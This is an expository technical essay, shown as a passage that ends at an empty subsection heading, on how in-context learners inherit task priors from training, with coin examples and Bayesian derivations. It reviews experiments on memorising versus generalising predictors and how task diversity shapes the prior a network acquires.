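# Recovering the Task Prior an In-Context Learner Inherits from Training

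## Task priors and where they come from

A trained model learns in context when it adapts to a task using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a large language model can continue in French. Much smaller networks do the same with simpler material, such as strings of coin tosses. In this literature, a task is the hidden rule or process that generates the examples, such as the translation rule or the coin's bias.

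A few examples rarely determine the task. After the single example 2 → 4, the correct output for 3 could be 6 (doubling), 9 (squaring) or 5 (adding two). A model that mostly answers 6 behaves as if doubling were more likely than squaring, even though the example doesn't favour doubling. A model's task prior is the set of weights over tasks that its behaviour implies before it has seen evidence about which task it faces. Real prompts are often short and ambiguous, so these weights determine much of what a model does with an unfamiliar request. The weights come from training, and under ideal conditions one can say exactly how.

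### Bayesian vocabulary, with coins

Suppose someone builds a training set from coin tosses. For each sequence, they take a coin from a bag in which 90% of the coins are fair and 10% have heads on both sides, toss it many times, and record the results but not which coin it was. A forecaster who knows what is in the bag sees a new sequence open with three heads and has to estimate the probability that the fourth toss is also heads.

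The prior is the pair of weights before any toss, 0.9 and 0.1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses for a given coin, which is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Here the products are 0.1125 and 0.1, so the two-headed coin has a posterior weight of 0.1/0.2125, or about 0.47. The posterior predictive is the forecast of the next item, averaged over tasks by their posterior weights. Here it gives heads a probability of 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.74.

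If the bag instead holds equal numbers of the two coins, the same three heads give the two-headed coin a weight of about 0.89, and the forecast of another head is about 0.94 rather than 0.74. The tosses and likelihoods are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

Log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, make the separation clearer. By Bayes' rule, the posterior log odds equal the prior log odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. Each head doubles the odds on the two-headed coin, whichever bag the coin came from, so three heads turn odds of 1:9 into 8:9 and odds of 1:1 into 8:1.

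Most coins of interest have an unknown bias between the extremes. The standard prior for such a coin is the Beta distribution, whose density at bias θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) for two positive numbers a and b. After h heads and t tails, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + h, b + t), and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (a + h)/(a + b + h + t). Beta(1, 1) treats every bias as equally likely, and its prediction after n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, on coins from this uniform prior. Their test prompt held 5 ones and 27 zeros, for which the correct posterior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of about 0.18. The distribution they recovered from the network's behaviour closely matched this posterior.

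| Heads seen, no tails | 10% two-headed, 90% fair | 50% two-headed, 50% fair | Uniform Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.9995 | 0.92 |

The table lists the probability of another head under each prior. After ten heads, the two bags of coins give almost the same probability. The uniform prior gives a lower one because it assigns zero probability to a coin that always lands heads. Evidence can override how a prior weights the tasks it includes, but it cannot add a task that the prior leaves out.

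### How log loss puts a prior into a network

A neural network learns these weights through meta-learning, which is training across many tasks so that the model learns how to learn a new one. In the usual set-up, a new task generates each training sequence. The network receives the items but not the task, and predicts each item from those before it. Its penalty for each prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct item.

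Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, worked out what a network that minimises this penalty has to compute. The argument is short. Take one particular context c, such as three heads. It turns up many times in the training data, and different tasks produce it on different occasions. Among the sequences that open with c, the share that came from task τ is

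P(τ | c) = P(τ) P(c | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(c | τ′),

where P(τ) is the frequency of task τ in training and the sum runs over all tasks τ′. This is Bayes' rule, reached by counting sequences. The item x therefore follows c with frequency

p(x | c) = Σ P(τ | c) P(x | c, τ),

summed over tasks, and that is the posterior predictive. Now let q(x | c) be the network's own forecast. Its average loss in this context is

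−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where the sum runs over possible next items. H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect forecaster, and nothing the network does can change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the loss in this context has a single lowest point, at q = p. The total training loss adds up one such term per context, each counting in proportion to how often the context occurs. A network that brought every term to its minimum would reproduce the posterior predictive of the training mixture.

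Of 160 sequences from the first bag, on average 144 come from fair coins and 16 from two-headed ones. Eighteen of the fair sequences and all 16 of the two-headed ones open with three heads, for a total of 34. A fourth head follows in nine of those fair sequences and all 16 two-headed ones, so its frequency after three heads is 25/34, or about 0.735. A network that matches this frequency makes the Bayesian forecast, even though no coin is labeled. Its prior is the mix of tasks in the training data, so a task that appears twice as often as another starts with twice the weight.

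*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes the result as amortised inference. The computation needed to average over tasks happens during training, and afterwards a single pass through the network maps a context directly to a prediction.

Trained networks come very close to the ideal in simple cases. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 in equal numbers, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. On the same test sequences, all from coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Two exact Bayesian forecasters, one with each prior, differ on those sequences by 2.290 bits, with a standard error of 0.015, so the advantage the first network gained from its training matches the advantage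 of the better prior to within the error.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the network can represent something close to the posterior predictive. Feder and Urbanke also built a source in which every symbol stood for a pair of values, each value followed its own independent chain, and the table matching symbols to pairs changed from one sequence to the next. They measured the extra loss per symbol relative to a forecaster that knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, it was 0.038 bits for the exact Bayesian forecaster, 0.124 for a Bayesian forecaster that ignores the pairing, and 0.143 and 0.134 for two-layer transformers in two runs. With eight layers and more training, the transformers reached 0.040. The two-layer networks thus did about as well as a forecaster that reasons correctly from too simple a model of the source. Similar average loss does not prove similar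 forecasts, but the result suggests that a small network's apparent prior may differ from the mixture in its training data.

The second assumption is that the network is fully optimised, which Ortega and colleagues themselves call "a very strong assumption". Training stops after a finite amount of data, and the optimiser may not have reached the minimum. The number of distinct training tasks can also be finite. The network may then follow either a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, or a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the wider distribution they were drawn from.

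Third, the contexts have to come from the training distribution. The training loss has no term for a context that never occurs and almost none for a very rare one, so the network's forecasts there depend largely on its architecture and the accidents of optimisation. Sometimes the network still matches the Bayesian forecast in such contexts. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbol labels of a paired source whose table had been fixed in training. They calculated in advance that a forecaster that never stopped using the old table would have a long-run loss of about 2.24 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian forecaster's loss was 2.30 and the transformer's was 2.31. The transformer kept treating the symbols as the old pairs despite the mounting evidence against this in the context. This result is for one source, and the derivation does not guarantee it elsewhere.

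The derivation also applies only to training by log loss, which is the only training a base model (a language model straight after pretraining) has had. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, often with a reward for good answers and a penalty for straying far from the base model. For an idealised version of this objective, Fan derives a closed-form optimum in which the base model's probability for each answer is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. In log odds, the difference in reward between two answers, divided by β, is added to the base model's preference between them. This result is about answers rather than tasks, and practical algorithms may not reach the optimum. Still, it implies that an assistant's leanings may combine the frequencies in its pretraining text with the preferences built into its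 reward, and testing the assistant alone would measure only their combined effect.

### From designed tasks to ordinary text

In meta-learning, an engineer chooses the tasks and how often each one comes up, so the ideal prior is known before training starts. Language-model pretraining has no such step. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in documents that people wrote for other purposes, so it is unclear what would count as a task or how to define its frequency.

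The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. The 2021 paper opens with a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. It had not been trained on lists of that form, but its training data included many short biographies, which tend to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the middle of such a document well, a model has to infer from the beginning what sort of document it is. On this account, in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt.

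The formal model treats pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, each of which generates text by moving through a series of unseen states. Each state emits a token and fixes the probabilities of the next state. In GINC, the synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues built, a state has two parts, an entity (such as Einstein) and a property (such as name, nationality or occupation). A table with a row for each entity and a column for each property gives the token to emit, so Einstein's row and the nationality column give "German". Within a document, the entity stays the same from one token to the next at least 90% of the time, while the property changes quickly.

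A "concept" in this model is the matrix of transition probabilities between properties. All concepts share the same entities and the same table of tokens, and differ only in which property tends to follow which. For example, name might usually be followed by nationality in one concept and by birthplace in another. To produce a document, the process draws one concept from a prior and uses it throughout. The concept and the property on which every example starts together determine the prompt's "task".

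Prompts are unusual documents under such a mixture because every boundary between examples contains an improbable jump, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that biographies do not make. Xie and colleagues proved that inference can still succeed. After n examples, the likelihood of a rival concept divided by that of the concept behind the prompt is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the tokens inside an example carry more information against the rival than the unnatural boundaries can obscure, r converges to a negative value and the ratio shrinks to zero. Once that happens for every rival, the model's most probable answer is the best one available. Longer examples help because they add information without adding boundaries.

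The experiments agree with this picture and show how much in-context learning depends on the pretraining mixture. GINC's pretraining set had 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in total, drawn from five concepts in equal proportion. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When Xie and colleagues pretrained on a single concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy, and in-context learning also failed when the pretraining transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training family, as expected if the network's prior gave those concepts no weight.

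A comparison of two networks trained on GINC documents is relevant to the assumption about contexts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples per prompt, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 on ordinary GINC documents and answered 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. How well a network fits its training documents therefore does not determine how well it answers prompts, which hardly resemble those documents.

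The theorem is also of limited use for finding the weights in a prior, because it describes what happens as examples accumulate, and by then the prior no longer matters, provided that the right concept had some weight to begin with. GINC's prior was uniform, so the experiments do not show how a network handles concepts of unequal frequency either. Xie and colleagues established that task priors in language models could plausibly come from regularities that run through whole documents, weighted by how common they are. No one has a list of those regularities for real text, let alone their frequencies, so a language model's prior has to be inferred from its behaviour.

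### Three things called a prior

"Prior" has at least three meanings in work on these models, and mixing them up is an easy way to misread a result. A single formula holds all of them. The probability of a text x before any evidence about the task is

p(x) = Σ w(k) ∫ P(x | θ, k) π(θ | k) dθ,

where k runs over tasks, or families of tasks, and θ stands for the parameters within a family. The left-hand side, p(x), is a prior over output strings. The density π(θ | k) is a prior over the parameters of one family, and the Beta distribution over a coin's bias is the standard example. The weights w(k) are the task prior.

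The prior over outputs does not determine the prior over tasks. A coin drawn from the bag with 10% two-headed coins has a 0.55 probability of landing heads on the first flip, and so does a bent coin with a bias of 0.55. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.74 for the coin from the bag but still 0.55 for the bent coin. The same problem arises with language models. A model may readily produce "Paris" because the word is common in its training text, so that alone is not evidence that the model assigns a high prior to the task of naming capitals.

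Whether something counts as a parameter or a task is partly a choice of description. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on three equally likely families of sources, each with its own parameters, and treated the unknown family as one more parameter. The exact forecaster then weights families and parameters by the same rule. After four symbols, the four-layer networks were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the exact forecaster in two runs. When the hidden variable is what a speaker or an agent is trying to achieve, w(k) becomes a prior over goals, although goals are far harder to list than families of Markov chains.

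### What "as if" means

A model has a task prior if it behaves as if it were a Bayesian who started with certain weights on the tasks, which is how Ortega and colleagues use the phrase "as if". The network need not store a table of tasks and weights. For example, the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) needs two counts and a division, and doesn't involve a Beta distribution, but it gives exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

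Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence about mechanism. Feder and Urbanke write that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", even though their networks agree with the exact forecaster to within hundredths of a bit. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that studies of language models could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorised templates, because the true posterior for natural language is unknown. The "as if" claim can also be false as a description of behaviour, since language models violate some of the consistency conditions that every Bayesian forecaster meets.

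A rival account holds that a transformer runs a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. The usual candidate is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) is an early statement of the idea, and *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites it among results showing that transformers with a suitable architecture can carry out such algorithms.

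The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts conflict less than they may seem to. In linear regression with fewer examples than unknown coefficients, many solutions fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. A Bayesian who assumes noise-free data and a symmetric bell-curve prior around zero reaches the same solution as a best estimate, so starting from zero has the same effect as that prior. Fan accordingly treats the gradient-descent account as complementary, and *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the Bayesian view to describe the target of pretraining and the algorithmic view to describe how a network learns to reach it. However, some algorithms produce forecasts that no prior could generate, and a network that ran one of them would have no task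 prior to recover, even if its answers were often right.

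## What training leaves behind when the tasks are known

A fully optimised network would inherit the task mix of its training data as its prior. Real networks are not fully optimised, so experimenters have to measure what they inherit. They can do this with small networks trained on artificial tasks, because they know every task and how often it appeared in training. They write down the ideal predictor for each prior the network might plausibly have acquired, give the network and the predictors the same contexts, and measure which predictor's forecasts are closest to the network's.

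In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues made this comparison with a single candidate prior. They trained small recurrent networks on 14 kinds of task simple enough that the ideal solution could be computed. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin tosses, and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each 20-step episode began with new task parameters drawn from a known prior. For the prediction tasks, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal forecast and the network's at every step, summed it over the episode and averaged it over 500 episodes. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal predictors, though their internal states matched less well. A Bayesian forecaster needs to store only the numbers of heads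 and tails, which are the same after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks represent the two histories differently.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, extended the comparison to transformers trained on mixtures of task families. In one experiment, each task was a list of ten regression coefficients. The first coefficient was 3 in half of the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the rest varied randomly around zero. To find out which coefficients a network was implicitly using, they collected its predictions at 20 test inputs and solved for the coefficients that would produce them. At every context length, the recovered coefficients were almost identical to the average coefficients under the exact posterior.

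In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues traced networks' inductive bias, the kind of rule they favour when several fit, to the training distribution. The tasks were curves built from sine and cosine waves with frequencies from 1 to 10. A network trained on curves that used all ten frequencies showed no preference among them when given only two examples. A second network was trained on an equal mix of ten families of curves. The first family used only frequency 1, the second used frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to all ten. Low frequencies therefore appeared more often in training, and this network preferred them when examples were few. When the researchers tilted the training mix towards high frequencies, the preference reversed.

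In all these experiments, the training program drew new parameters for every sequence, so the tasks seen in training were practically the same as the distribution they were drawn from. The two differ when training reuses a finite set of tasks.

### Two priors from one training set

Suppose an experimenter draws three coin biases from the uniform distribution and gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A network then trains on many sequences from these coins, with an equal number from each. The memorising predictor has a prior of one third on each coin and zero on every other bias. The generalising predictor has the uniform prior from which the experimenter drew the biases.

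If the context is ten heads in ten flips, its likelihood is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, for the third coin, 0.001 for the fair coin and a ten-millionth for the first. After rescaling, the memorising predictor gives the third coin a weight of 0.991 and the fair coin 0.009, so it forecasts another head with probability of about 0.80. The generalising predictor uses the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) and forecasts 11/12, or about 0.92. A longer run of heads would widen the gap, because the memorising predictor's forecast cannot exceed 0.8.

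The memorising predictor has the lower training loss because every training sequence comes from one of the three coins. A network that outputs 0.92 has learned a prior that includes coins absent from its training data.

This test works only in contexts where the two predictions differ. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 before the first flip and after five heads and five tails, so neither context can show which prior the network has.

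Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the comparison into a single number. Let h be the trained network, M the memorising predictor, G the generalising predictor, and d a measure of the distance between two sets of forecasts. The relative distance is

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, where r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M).

A network that matches G has d(h, G) = 0 and d(h, M) = d(G, M), so r is −1 and the relative distance is 0. A network that matches M has a relative distance of 1. Wurgaft and colleagues used either the Euclidean distance or a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence for d. If d is simply the absolute difference between probabilities, a network that predicts 0.90 after the ten heads is 0.017 from G and 0.103 from M, while G and M are 0.119 apart. Its relative distance is 0.14, so it is much closer to generalising than to memorising.

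A forecast of 0.99 would score exactly 0 on the same scale, although neither predictor gives that forecast. Relative distance shows which of the two candidates is closer but not whether either is close, so readers also need the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues report.

### Three settings

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers from scratch in three settings. In each, they drew D tasks once from a wide distribution and built every training sequence from those tasks. They call D the task diversity.

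"Balls and urns" is the coin example with more outcomes. A task is an urn with a fixed mix of ball types, usually eight, and a sequence is a series of draws with replacement. The memorising predictor weights the D training urns by how well each fits the draws so far. The generalising predictor treats every mix as equally likely before any draws. With eight types, if n(i) of the first n draws were type i, it gives type i a probability of (n(i) + 1)/(n + 8) on the next draw.

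In linear regression, a task is a list of coefficients w. Each example pairs an input vector x with an output y, which is w·x plus noise. The memorising predictor averages the D training lists, weighting each in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients and is the Bayesian solution for a Gaussian prior over w. Networks here minimise squared error instead of log loss, so the best forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive. The argument from training frequencies is otherwise the same.

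The classification setting mixes several tasks in one sequence. Each task is a random vector, called an item, paired with a label of 0 or 1. The context lists noisy copies of items with their labels and ends with another noisy copy of one of those items, whose label the network must supply. The memorising predictor can recognise the item as one of the D from training and recall its label. The generalising predictor treats every item as new, so it has to find the matching item in the context and copy its label.

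### Task diversity and training length

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced the regression setting in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on tasks with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per sequence, and varied the number of training tasks up to 2²⁰, about a million. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks performed like the memorising predictor, which is excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, the networks moved towards ridge regression. They did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but somewhat worse on the training tasks, so they had not fully minimised their training loss.

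Raventós and colleagues then held the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of sequences per task. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), further training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, although one would expect repetition to push them towards memorising, as it did with fewer tasks. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², which did not change when they trained the network four times as long.

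Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had only memorised the tasks imprecisely, which would spread its prior into the gaps between them. They blurred the memorising predictor's prior by placing a small Gaussian cloud around each training task, with the width chosen to work best on new tasks. The transformers still outperformed this predictor. The training tasks also don't need to fill the space of possible tasks. When the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, although the volume of the space grows exponentially. The networks seem to have learned the distribution that generated the tasks, even though nothing in the training signal specified it.

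Panwar and colleagues followed the same regression problem over the course of training and found that some networks generalise first and memorise later.

| Number of training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never becomes low | Matches the memorising predictor |
| 16 to 64 | Improves somewhat | Matches the memorising predictor |
| 128 to 2,048 | Reaches the level of ridge regression, then worsens | Lies between the two predictors |
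| 4,096 to about a million | Reaches the level of ridge regression and stays there | Matches ridge regression |

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in all three settings. At a fixed training length, the networks went from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks increased. At intermediate task diversity, longer training returned them to memorising. Two checkpoints of the same network can therefore have different task priors.

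### Loss against complexity

If memorising gives a lower training loss, it is puzzling that networks generalise at all, and more so that they do it first. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both facts by treating training itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds of the memorising predictor against the generalising one are

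η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is the generalising predictor's average training loss minus the memorising predictor's. Evidence for memorising accumulates in proportion to this difference, but more slowly than the number of steps because of the exponent 1 − α. Wurgaft and colleagues take that form from the power laws by which the loss of neural networks usually falls during training.

ΔK is the prior advantage of the simpler hypothesis. It equals log 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β), where K is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. K can't be computed exactly, so it is estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard tools and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor, M, gets longer as D grows because it has to store all D tasks, while the generalising predictor, G, needs only a formula. The predicted forecast is a weighted average of the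 two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M. The constants α, β and γ are free parameters.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the loss term can overtake it. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time,

N* = [ΔK/(γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the crossover time. Adding tasks raises ΔK and can also lower ΔL, because the two predictors give similar answers when the training tasks are dense enough. The crossover time therefore grows faster than D and can become longer than any practical training run. A network trained on very many tasks would then keep generalising until training ended.

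The formula closely fits the transformers' behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated its three constants from checkpoints of 11 training runs, and repeated the analysis for 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and task size. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions and agreed with 92% of their classifications. For balls and urns, its rank correlation with the transformers' forecasts was 0.97. The predicted weight on the memorising predictor also correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in every setting, although they had not fitted the formula to those distances. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents with a smaller β, meaning a lighter penalty on complexity. These results are for sequences from the training tasks, and they leave the extension to new tasks for later work.

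They also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training moves a network only towards ridge regression. In balls and urns, relative distance kept moving slowly towards memorising even at high diversity. The disagreement may come partly from the measures. Raventós and colleagues tracked the absolute distance to ridge regression, but a network that is still losing its general errors can move closer to both predictors. Relative distance shows only which one it approaches faster.

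Under the formula, a network in transition may have no task prior to recover, because the weight on M depends on training and stays the same whatever the context contains, whereas a Bayesian would update it. For example, a forecaster that always averages the two coin predictors equally gives heads a probability of 0.86 after ten heads. A Bayesian who started with half of the prior on the three coins and half on the uniform distribution would give 0.88, because ten heads are better evidence for the uniform half. The averaging forecaster also assigns heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.0895 and heads-tails-heads 0.0892. The difference is small enough to miss, but every prior over coins makes those two probabilities equal, so this forecaster has no task prior.

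A prior exists at either end of the transition. Raventós and colleagues call the high-diversity networks "non-Bayesian" because they depart from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether a learner is Bayesian depends on the assumptions one grants it. For recovering a prior, this dispute is mostly about terminology, because ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior. A network that matches ridge regression therefore has that prior instead of one limited to the training tasks.

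### When the prior gives a task little weight

Recent theory describes how quickly examples in the context can make up for an unfavourable prior. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from an identity for squared error. Let f be any predictor's forecast, and b the Bayesian forecast, which is the mean of the true value given the context. Then

average error of f = average of (f − b)² + average posterior variance.

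The cross term vanishes because b is the mean of the true value given the context. The first part, the Bayes gap, measures how far the network is from the ideal predictor, and better pretraining can shrink it. The second part is the uncertainty about the task that remains given the context. It is the same for every predictor, and only more examples reduce it.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, the Bayes gap shrinks as the number and length of the pretraining prompts increase. They draw a new task for each prompt, so the number of prompts is also the number of tasks. Their bound does not cover the case that Raventós and colleagues studied, in which a limited set of tasks recurs.

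Their result on posterior variance applies to any architecture and contains the prior explicitly. Suppose the task belongs to one of several families, and the true family has prior weight a. Under conditions that make each example informative on average, the extra error from not knowing the family after k examples is at most a constant times

((1 − a)/a) e^(−Ik/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Ck),

where T is the number of families, I is the least information per example that favours the true family over a rival, and C is another positive rate. Only the first term depends on the prior. If a falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the factor (1 − a)/a rises from 1 to 99, and it takes about 9.2/I further examples to bring the term back down. With I equal to 1, nine or ten examples are enough to cancel a hundredfold disadvantage. The trace of a prior over families thus fades quickly, and forecasts from long contexts will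 contain little of it.

Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mix of linear and non-linear regression tasks. Its error closely followed that of a Bayesian predictor with the mixture as its prior. After a few examples, its error approached that of a Bayesian predictor that already knew which family the task came from.

More examples can make up for a small prior weight, but not for a weight of zero. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the average divergence between the true task and the tasks that the posterior favours after T examples. The leading term of their bound is proportional to log(1/π)/T, where π is the prior weight of the true task, or its prior density if tasks form a continuum. Reducing the weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this term, and doubling the number of examples brings it back to its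 original value. The theorem requires π to be above zero. In a refined version that allows zero, the error no longer vanishes as examples accumulate. In the three-coin example, the memorising predictor gives a bias of 0.9 no prior weight, so on flips of a coin with that bias it settles on 0.8, while the generalising predictor converges on 0.9.

The relevant weight is a task's weight in the prior the network acquired. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained with high task diversity solved regression tasks that were not in their training set, so their prior must have given those tasks some weight. A task's absence from the training data therefore does not show that a network's prior excludes it.

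The shape of the training distribution somewhat affects how far the acquired prior reaches. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from distributions with the same variance but different tails, where heavier tails mean more frequent extreme coefficients. Networks trained with light tails did best on tasks near the centre of the distribution, and those trained with heavy tails did best on tasks far from it. The networks trained with heavy tails lost this advantage when there were few training tasks, which is consistent with another of Azizian and Hasan's theorems, that heavy tails increase the number of tasks a network needs in order to generalise.

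### Supplying the prior in the context

In all of these designs, training fixes the prior, and changing it requires retraining. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) instead supplies the prior through the context. Its transformer first receives 20 complete datasets of 50 examples each, marked as background, and then the examples of the target task. Each background dataset comes from a different task, but all 20 tasks come from the same prior. In the basic version, a task is a list of eight regression coefficients scattered around a common mean μ. This mean changes from one training sequence to the next, so the network has to estimate it from the background datasets and use it as the centre of its prior for the target task.

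Zhu and colleagues compared the network with Bayesian samplers that were given the correct form of the model. One was also given μ, and another had to infer it from the same 20 datasets. The network closely matched the sampler that inferred μ when μ was within the training range. A network without the background datasets did worse, especially when the target task had few examples.

A network could also have improved by mistakenly treating the background examples, which come from other tasks, as extra evidence about the target task. Zhu and colleagues tested for this by holding five target examples fixed and changing only the background datasets. The network's forecasts stayed much closer to those of the sampler that knew the true prior than to those of a sampler that pooled all the data as if it came from a single task, which indicates that the background datasets functioned as a prior. The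 same design could help test methods of recovering priors, because the experimenter sets the right answer and can change it without retraining.

The mechanism can fail when the test data come from a different period than the training data. On real temperature records from 2019, two background datasets improved the network's log loss on randomly held-out data from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better, and the loss can be negative for continuous quantities). But when the network trained on the first half of the year and predicted the second, the background datasets raised the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. The network evidently relied on correlations between datasets that held in the training months but not in the later ones.

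### Inferring a task and using it

Forecasts reveal task weights only if the network uses its inferred task correctly. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) separated inferring the task from using it. They built a transformer in which one part compresses the examples into a short vector and another part answers the query from that vector alone. This bottleneck prevents the direct comparison between the query and each example that might let an ordinary transformer answer without working out the task.

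The bottleneck learned the correct task variables, such as the coefficients in a regression, but gave no general advantage on unfamiliar data. In regression, Mittal and colleagues found that both designs did much worse on queries with three times the spread of the training queries. Performance on these queries improved considerably when they replaced the learned answering stage with the true function. The network had identified the task but could not apply it far from its training inputs.

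An audit could easily mistake an error caused by unfamiliar inputs for evidence about the prior. Suppose a network has correctly inferred that the rule is doubling, but answers 150 for an input of 100 because its training inputs never exceeded 10. Someone who inferred task weights from the answers would conclude that the network favours some other rule. Wakayama and Suzuki's theory supports this distinction. When only the distribution of inputs changes, the mismatch between training and test affects the Bayes gap, and they bound this effect by the distance between the two distributions. Test inputs should therefore resemble training inputs as closely as possible, even when the tasks are new.

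### From small networks to language models

The finite-task experiments gave every training task the same frequency, so they show which tasks a prior covers but little about how it ranks them. For a language model, the ranking is usually of more interest, because a large model can perform most of the candidate tasks if the prompt specifies them clearly. Of these studies, the wave experiment by Panwar and colleagues comes closest to testing ranking, but it used a new task for every sequence.

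The value of the diversity threshold does not carry over to language models either. It ranged from about 2¹¹ to 2¹⁶ tasks across modest changes in network size and number of coefficients, and Raventós and colleagues also lowered it by strengthening weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. Language models have far more capacity than these networks, which favours memorising, and far more varied training data, which favours generalising. We could in principle use the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues to weigh these effects, but it requires the loss and compressed length of both ideal predictors, which nobody can write down for ordinary text. A model could also memorise in one domain and generalise in another.

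The artificial networks also trained on sequences with the same format as their test prompts. Language models mostly did not, and assistants have also gone through post-training. The fact that the artificial networks match a Bayesian predictor in regression is therefore weak evidence that a commercial assistant updates coherently on a prompt.

The largest gap is still the missing list of tasks. Even in artificial settings, two candidate predictors can be too few. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a study that needed four to describe the behaviour of networks trained on Markov chains. With a language model, the investigator has to propose the tasks, and the recovered weights will cover only those tasks.

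## Choosing what to recover and what behaviour can identify

The auditor of a language model has to propose the tasks and fix the prompt wording and model version, because the recovered weights depend on all three. Even then, some features of the prior may be impossible to recover, however many forecasts the auditor collects.

### The list, the wording and the snapshot

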